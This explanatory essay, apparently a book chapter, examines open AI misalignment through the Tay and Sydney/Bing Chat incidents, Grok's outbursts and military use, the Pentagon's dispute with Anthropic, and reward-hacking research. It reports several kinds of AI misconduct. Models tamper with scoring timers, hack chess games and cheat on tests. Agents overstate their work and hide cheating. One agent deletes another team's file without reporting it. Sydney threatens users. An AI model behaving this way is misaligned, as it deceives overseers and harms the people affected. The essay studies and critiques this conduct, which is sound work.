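Microsoft's researchers and its Bing search team released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) described it as an experimental research project. Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft meant its replies to be amusing. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours it was repeating racially charged remarks and then producing its own. It used a racial slur and called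 feminism a "cancer" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to make Tay misbehave. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said it would bring Tay back only when confident it could better anticipate malicious users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on March 30, and the bot posted about drugs.

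### Warnings before the launch of Bing Chat

Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) wrote that the complaint described the same behavior that later became famous.

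According to The Decoder, the bot became very rude after the user told it that Sophia, a humanoid robot project, was better. When the user threatened to report it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative answered but did not seem to know what the users were talking about, and asked whether it was "a Bing issue".

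Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the public launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this kind. Matsakis reports that Parakhin later conceded his team seemed to have overlooked some. If so, the misalignment was not yet open, because the people who could stop the system had not seen the complaints.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, may have given Microsoft a clearer warning. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft early that year not to rush the model into Bing without more training. The model was an unfinished version of GPT-4, and OpenAI expected it would take time to reduce its inaccurate or bizarre replies. Neowin notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

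Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such decisions. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that the board reviewed powerful models before their first release and had done so for GPT-4. But in April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4 and later confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

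It is unclear whether the user who complained in November was talking to GPT-4. In February 2023 Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old name for a feature running on "earlier models". If the user was talking to GPT-4, Microsoft had more than two months' notice of how its new product could behave.

### The launch and the first fixes

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters. Chief executive Satya Nadella described a "new paradigm" in search, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to use its technology in many other products, according to Fortune (2023).

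A week later, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described the first complaints. The chatbot told a Digital Trends reporter that it wanted to be human. It told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he and his spouse did not love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot (Business Insider, 2023). It also threatened users.

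Microsoft published its explanation, *The new Bing & Edge*, on the evening of February 15. Roose's column about his conversation appeared the next morning, according to GeekWire. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not "in line with our designed tone". It expected that most users would never see this, and reported that 71 percent of users had given Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs up.

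That figure is a poor measure of the danger, since a search engine can answer most questions well and still threaten a few people. Calling it a problem of tone also made it sound like a minor product fault. Microsoft acknowledged the behavior, but its public response stayed near the lowest degree of openness, where people see misbehavior and treat it as an ordinary software problem.

Within days, in a second post also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply, so sessions now ended at a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. The limit affected few users. Microsoft said that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

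Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns, said it intended to raise it further, and let users choose precise, balanced or creative replies. By June it had relaxed the limits again.

Meanwhile, Microsoft was giving more people access to Bing Chat. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) announced the expansion to phones and Skype on February 22, six days after Roose's column. In May, Microsoft (2023) ended the waiting list and announced that Bing would save users' chat histories.

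### What caused the behavior

Microsoft offered two explanations. Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it.

A language model produces a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. In a chat, that text includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. After one angry reply, another becomes more likely, and each further outburst adds to the pattern. Starting a new chat removes the earlier text, which is why limiting the length of chats could help without any change to the model.

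Copying the user's tone does not fully explain the complaint from India, though. The Decoder reports that the user had praised a rival robot, and that the bot's reply was far more hostile than this warranted.

It is still unclear why this model turned hostile so easily. OpenAI's reported warning suggests that the model had too little training. Some outside commentators have guessed that Microsoft skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they prefer, but published accounts conflict on this. If the commentators are right, limiting the length of chats left the main cause in place.

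### Persona and goal

Sydney talked about wanting to be human and wanting Roose's love. This does not establish that the system was trying to get either.

A persona is a character that a model adopts, with its own way of talking and often its own stated wishes. A goal is an outcome that a system steers toward, changing its methods if something gets in the way. An actor playing a poisoner may talk convincingly about wanting to kill a rival, but will not poison the other actor's drink even if there is poison backstage. Knowing what the actor does after the play would help show whether the actor really wants the rival dead.

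Researchers could also look at how a model behaves once the conversation no longer calls for the character. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to leave his wife. If this is only a persona, it should fade once the user clears the chat and asks for a recipe. If the model has a goal of ending the marriage, it might keep pursuing that goal without Sydney's dramatic language, for example by recommending a restaurant where the couple once had a terrible fight, or by giving the wife bad advice when she uses the same chatbot.

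The published conversations show no behavior of this second kind, but they are weak evidence against it because Sydney had few ways to pursue anything outside a chat. A system that starts each conversation with no memory of the last would also struggle to carry out a long plan, whatever goals it had learned in training.

A persona can still be a lasting property of a model. Similar insults appeared in India in November and in the United States in February, which suggests that the model tended to fall into this character with different users. Clearing one chat would end that episode without removing the tendency.

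A persona can still cause harm. A model playing a vengeful character might send a damaging email, if it could send email, because the character would. The definition of misalignment used so far includes systems that only behave as if they have unwanted goals, so Sydney was misaligned even if it was only playing a character. But the distinction matters, because a persona is most likely to cause harm in conversations that bring out the character, while a system with a harmful goal might act on it during routine work, without provocation.

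### Why Microsoft made different decisions

Microsoft publicly justified testing Bing Chat on real users by saying that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". This argument is sensible, but it would have applied to Tay as well. Microsoft also said that users had provoked both chatbots. The different outcomes must therefore have another explanation, which has to be partly inferred.

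| Possible reason | What sources document | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would steal the new Bing's thunder | That this fear, or rivalry with Google, kept the chatbot online after it misbehaved |
| Value of the product | Tay was an experiment, while Nadella presented Bing Chat as a new kind of search | That Microsoft would have withdrawn a less valuable chatbot |
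| Ease of a partial fix | Microsoft could shorten chats while affecting few users | That it would have withdrawn Bing Chat if no such fix had existed |
| Kind of harm | Tay posted racist remarks in public, while Bing Chat insulted or threatened people in separate chats | That Microsoft found the second kind of harm easier to tolerate |

Most of the evidence about competition concerns the launch. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push* expresses a common suspicion that Microsoft rushed to get more people using its search engine, which earns money from advertising. A company in a hurry to launch would presumably also be reluctant to withdraw the product, but that is a further inference.

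Microsoft probably kept Bing Chat online and withdrew Tay in large part because Bing Chat was easier to fix. Limiting the length of its chats still left it useful for ordinary searches. The same limit would have done little for Tay, which could offend thousands of people with a single post. Microsoft would have needed to control what Tay wrote or who could influence it, and had no commercial product to save by doing so.

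The kind of harm may also have mattered, but companies do not always withdraw a chatbot that is abusive in public. xAI's Grok later stayed in use after its own abusive output.

Attitudes may also have changed between 2016 and 2023. Matsakis wrote that stories about rogue chatbots had become "a familiar trope", and a company may find it easier to withstand an embarrassment the public has come to expect. But in 2022 Meta withdrew a science chatbot after the chatbot invented a study about the benefits of eating crushed glass, so withdrawal was still a normal response, and Microsoft could have chosen it.

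### Iterative correction or a bad precedent?

On a favorable reading, Microsoft handled Bing Chat roughly as a company should handle a new technology. It began with a limited preview, learned of a problem its own tests had missed, explained it within nine days and quickly introduced limits to fix it, which it then relaxed in steps. Matsakis partly supports this view, arguing that companies need not take chatbots down whenever they misbehave. But she thinks they should be open about the faults and how they built the systems, and she criticizes Microsoft for not initially revealing the tests in India.

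Those tests weaken the favorable reading. If companies test products on real people to learn from them, Microsoft should have noticed a user who asked it to remove or fix the bot. OpenAI's reported warning gave Microsoft another reason to wait.

The order of Microsoft's actions is also a problem, because step-by-step correction works best if the developer checks each fix before expanding the product's use. Microsoft extended Bing Chat to phones and Skype less than a week after limiting the length of chats. When it announced the limit, it said it would explore longer chats as feedback came in, but did not specify how the chatbot would have to improve first.

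Microsoft had been stricter with Tay, which was to stay offline until the company was confident about the risk. Bing Chat stayed online while Microsoft worked on the problem, so the burden of proof had moved to anyone who wanted to take it offline. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal the night before Challenger's launch, with far more at stake.

Keeping Bing Chat online was nevertheless defensible because it had little power to act. In its first week, users were still asking Microsoft to let it book flights and send email. It could frighten or mislead people, which can be serious, but it had no obvious means of carrying out its threats, and Microsoft could have switched it off at any time.

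The first three claims of the open misalignment scenario therefore came true on a small scale when Microsoft saw the misbehavior, patched it and expanded the system's use. The fourth claim, that stopping becomes impossible or requires giving up too much, did not come true. Microsoft's tolerance of a rude search assistant is weak evidence that it would tolerate similar behavior from a system that controls money or weapons.

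Microsoft planned to connect Bing to more tools. In May 2023 it announced that outside developers would be able to build on Bing to help people "take actions on their queries and complete tasks". With such tools, a chatbot that slipped back into the Sydney persona could do more than write threats.

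## Grok's outbursts and its government contracts

Bing Chat could do little except talk. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a worse public record, and the US military has used a version of it in a war. Grok is therefore a harder test of whether public misbehavior keeps a system away from important work.

### Three public incidents

Grok answers users on the social network X, which xAI acquired in 2025. On May 14 of that year, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites its answer to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why Grok was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic.

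xAI agreed that an instruction was to blame. It said that somebody had made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The replies lasted a few hours, and xAI reversed the change. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and have a team monitor the chatbot around the clock. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

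Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the new instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also deleted some of the posts and temporarily took Grok offline, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025).

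In its apology, xAI blamed an update containing outdated code. JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reports that the update ran for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised constant monitoring. xAI also tested which of Grok's instructions had caused the posts, and Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The instruction that xAI had removed on July 8 was not among them, so its first fix may have missed the main cause.

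In late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied images posted between December 25 and January 1 and found that 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Most of those people appeared to be women. Some users made sexualized images of children.

X first said that paying subscribers could keep using the feature, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. On January 14, at least 20 days after the trouble began, xAI limited image editing for all users. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Grok should refuse to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might have unexpected results. On the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still use Grok to put real people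 in swimwear.

This time governments intervened. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide, and California opened an investigation. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), announced a formal investigation of X on January 12 and continued it after xAI imposed the new limits. On February 3 it set out its next steps, but explained that British online safety law only partly covers AI chatbots.

### From a first contract to a war

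On July 9, 2025, a day after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes a post from the outburst in which Grok mentioned the coming launch. Within a week of the launch, the Pentagon hired xAI, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to develop AI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Officials had probably chosen xAI before the posts, since such contracts take time to arrange, but they did not delay the award.

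In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question the contract, partly because of Grok's antisemitic posts. The Pentagon kept xAI as a supplier. On January 12, 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced in a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

By June the Pentagon was crediting Grok with a part in the war against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn statement that a government version of Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes, according to Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*. Stanley had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance, because he was supporting the government's effort to keep an xAI data center near Memphis open against a lawsuit over air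 pollution. But the government's argument in court that closing the data center would harm national security also shows how a system becomes harder to stop once the military relies on it.

On August 31 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. This gave 3 million workers access to special versions of the two models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Both had met the security level for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

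By late 2026, after three public incidents, Grok had gone from its first government contract to being used in wartime and offered on a platform open to 3 million people.

### Was Grok misaligned?

A system can do something terrible because its owner wants it to, because a user asks for it, or because it behaves in a way nobody intended, and only the last is misalignment.

| Incident | What people asked for | What Grok did | Likely source of the problem |
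|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Someone with access to the system prompt told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic | Gave the response even when it was irrelevant | The person who changed the prompt, and weak controls at xAI |
| July 2025 | xAI told Grok not to fear giving offense and to match the tone of other posts | Praised Hitler | xAI's instructions and probably the model itself |
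| Around January 2026 | Users asked for sexualized pictures of real people | Often made them | The users, and xAI's decision to allow it |

In May, Grok seems to have followed an instruction, though clumsily. xAI's leaders may not have wanted the result, but the main failure was their weak control over who could edit the prompt. If they had wanted it, Grok would have been a propaganda tool working as intended. That would be a serious danger, but a different one from misalignment, because a better-aligned model might produce the propaganda more skillfully.

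The January images are also weak evidence of misalignment. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reports that users got them with simple text prompts, so hacking is a poor explanation for most of them. X also made a product choice when it let paying subscribers continue after learning what people were doing with the feature.

The July posts are a better example of misalignment. xAI wanted Grok to be provocative, but it called the result "horrific", and there is little reason to think it wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. It also said the underlying model was not the cause. Its experiments could show which instructions triggered the posts, but they could not rule out that the model contributed. Researchers could test this by giving the same instructions to other companies' models. If those models became rude without praising Hitler, something about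 Grok's training would have contributed.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn from unfiltered online text and do not precisely understand their system prompts. On this view, the new instructions made toxic material from the training data more likely to appear in Grok's output. If so, "MechaHitler" may have been only a persona, like Microsoft's Sydney, though that would still count as misalignment.

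### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was giving Grok more work, it was removing Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, differed in what they would let the military do with their models. The main record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

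American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

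In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which could let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The two threats were inconsistent, because the government would have little reason to compel the supply of a model it considered a security risk.

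Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both gave the military up to six months to switch, so the Pentagon would keep using a system it officially considered a national security threat until it could replace it. Some delay is normal when replacing software, but this case shows that even an official finding of danger may not lead to an immediate halt.

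Amodei gave two reasons for Anthropic's restrictions. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said a private company should not be able to constrain lawful military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. If so, he had reason to object, because soldiers may not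 have time to consult a supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more general case for the Pentagon, arguing that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but that commanders cannot be sure an essential system will be available if the company reserves control over its lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one to stop defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth initially ordered.

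Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally made the designation. She cited news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April.

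The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision, saying that it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

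In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on November 20.

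### How military demand changes a developer's choices

In the race model discussed earlier, a fairly small fine for skipping precautions was enough to make full safety worthwhile. The Pentagon instead penalized a developer for keeping a precaution. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, according to Reuters reporter Queen. Other developers could see what a similar refusal might cost them. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Since Hegseth required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, xAI has presumably accepted it.

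This matters for open misalignment because Anthropic itself warned that Claude was not good enough to use in autonomous weapons. A developer that had seen its model misbehave and wanted to keep it away from weapons would face the same pressure from the Pentagon. However, Anthropic did not say that Claude had harmful goals, and the Pentagon could demand the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons without planning to do so.

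The Pentagon's treatment of Grok also makes it hard to believe that unpredictability was the main problem with Claude. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said the Pentagon still had a legitimate concern because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that other models are opaque too. If unpredictability were enough to exclude a model, the Pentagon would have at least as much reason to exclude Grok, given its public record.

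xAI's record also bears on Michael's fear that a supplier could change a model in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had no means of altering Claude on military systems. At xAI, by the company's own account, somebody had bypassed the review process in May 2025 and changed what Grok said to the public within hours. The military version may well have better protection, but the risk that Michael described had actually occurred with the public Grok.

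### Is it reasonable to keep using Grok?

The best defense of the contracts is that soldiers use a different product from the chatbot that praised Hitler. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes "Grok for Government" as tailored to military users. Grok's July posts depended on instructions written for X and on hostile posts that it imitated. A version with different instructions and no connection to X would lack both triggers.

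This is a good reason not to expect a military planner to receive antisemitic rants. It is a weaker reason not to expect other failures, because the two versions probably share much of their training. The security level that Grok cleared for GenAI.mil covers how sensitive data is stored and processed, not whether the model gives accurate answers or follows instructions as intended.

Defenders can also argue that a model's offensive speech is weak evidence about its reliability in other work. A surgeon with vile opinions may operate well, and a model that insults people on X might still summarize a supply report accurately. But the July incident revealed a more general weakness, because a few lines of instructions about tone had effects that xAI did not foresee. Military users write instructions too, and those could also have unforeseen effects.

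The evidence that Grok works well for the military is mostly about speed. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September Michael told reporters that users of Maven, a military system that relies on commercial AI models, found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. Stanley's statement is about the number of targets. Neither statement covers how often Grok was wrong, for example by misidentifying a building. Greater speed could make such errors more dangerous if people have less time to check each target, though many teams may have been working at once.

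Grok's error rate on realistic military tasks, compared with those of other models and human staff, would be better evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model this way before using it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and they may well do the same with Grok. Tests for cheating would also be more informative than offensive posts. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's public tests in late 2026, which is a much stronger reason for caution than the "MechaHitler" posts, even if the military uses a different version.

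A sensible policy would limit Grok to work that people can check until the Pentagon knows Grok's error rate. The public outbursts alone do not justify withdrawing Grok, nor do the Pentagon's statements about speed justify expanding its use.

If Grok did badly, the Pentagon could probably still replace it. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the military's classified work on Claude had moved to other models, slightly behind a 180-day deadline. The military moved this work during a war, which is evidence that a military can give up a system it relies on.

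However, the Pentagon replaced one AI with others. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, and having several suppliers does make it easier to drop one whose model misbehaves. But if all the available models had the same serious fault, the Pentagon would have to go back to working without AI, and having several suppliers would not make that easier.

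## Reward hacking as a bug or a sign of misaligned goals

Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its test runs, and whether that should worry the Pentagon depends on why it cheated. If a badly written test taught it a shortcut, engineers can fix the test and continue. But if training gave it a lasting tendency to look successful by any means, it will still have that tendency on the next task after the test is fixed. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits today's models. Those who accept the first have a reasonable argument for continuing to use a system they have caught cheating.

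### How a test can teach cheating

Developers often cannot measure what they want directly, so they reward something that tends to go with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests as a proxy for working code. A unit test runs a piece of code on an example and checks the answer.

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. The scoring program runs the function on two lists, (3, 9, 4) and (7, 2), and awards a point if the answers are 9 and 7. The model could write a function that compares the numbers, or it could cheat by writing one that returns 9 for (3, 9, 4) and 7 for every other list. The second function is useless, but it earns the same point because the scoring program checks only those two answers.

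Now suppose the task is harder, and honest attempts pass only 40 percent of the time, while cheats always pass. The model cheats in 2 percent of its attempts at first, and each round of training makes an approach more or less common in proportion to its average score. The ratio of cheats to honest attempts grows 2.5-fold each round (1 ÷ 0.4). After five rounds the model cheats about two-thirds of the time, and after ten rounds more than 99 percent. Real training adjusts a neural network in many small steps and is messier than this, but it also pushes the model toward cheating.

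Giving no points to cheats that a detector catches may not stop cheating from spreading. If the detector catches half of them, a cheat still scores 0.5 points on average, against 0.4 for honest work, so cheating keeps spreading, though more slowly. In this example, the detector has to catch more than 60 percent of cheats before honest work scores higher on average.

The same thing happens outside programming. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to change another model's beliefs, rewarded only for how far the beliefs moved. The training increased the use of several misaligned strategies. Out of 42 strategies, misrepresentation and false information were among those most strongly associated with a change of belief. Several honest strategies were also associated with success, so the reward did not require dishonesty, but training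 could favor whatever worked and was easiest to find.

### How often models cheat

The best public comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan averages each of the 20 models' results over 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

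| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

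Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a scoring program. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may have been indifferent to the other team or just careless, and Gray Swan's count does not separate the two.

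In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see the scoring program. When METR asked it to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the timer. When METR asked afterwards whether such behavior matched what the user intended, o3 answered no all ten times.

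Another group, Palisade Research, told models to win a chess game against an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs.

Those rates cannot be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because they depend heavily on the task. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI, the government institute that ran the test, had not prompted any of the models to cheat. It treats its counts as lower bounds because it may have missed cases.

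### Two readings of the same behavior

In the engineering view, cheating comes from a flaw in tests, instructions or training that developers can find and fix. Sometimes the test is at fault. The American standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. An agent that uses such information may not have done anything its developers would mind in real work. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to describing even serious incidents as AI "going rogue" because he considers it unhelpful to treat software as a person.

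Unclear instructions can also lead to reward hacking. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. He then added a file defining "your ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five further games, the model read the definition, did not use the engine and lost.

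Five games is a small sample. A model that still used the engine 40 percent of the time would have about an 8 percent chance of avoiding it in all five. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports on the first 20 games. An honest player who thought the engine was allowed would have had no reason to leave it out, although a careless one might have left it out anyway.

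A larger experiment suggests that clear instructions prevent much but not all of the cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, 37 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four cases a warning made cheating more common. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

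Unclear instructions cannot explain the 8.5 percent. Developers can only forbid the cheats they think of. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built a set of tasks with known loopholes to test whether instructions also prevent cheats that they do not mention.

The other reading treats cheating as evidence of a system's goals. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, gives a version of it in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). He argues that reinforcement learning produces systems that act as though they were pursuing whatever earned them rewards in training, much as a plant seeks sunlight. He is not suggesting that these systems have feelings or human intentions. A larger model that has trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, so he proposes predicting what stronger agents will do by asking what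 a rational agent with those goals would do.

According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, which summarizes a 2026 interview, Bengio thinks reinforcement learning inevitably leads to reward hacking. A reward-hacking agent would flatter or mislead the people who rate it if this raised its score. It would also have reason to seek power and to avoid being switched off. Bengio thinks misbehavior could become more severe as models improve unless developers change how they train them.

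In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports from months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while saying they had finished. He once had several agents attempt the same problem and asked another to merge their results. One result had an excellent score because of blatant cheating. The merging agent didn't draw attention to this, and he wasted time improving the combined version. When he asked directly, the agent said at once that there had been cheating.

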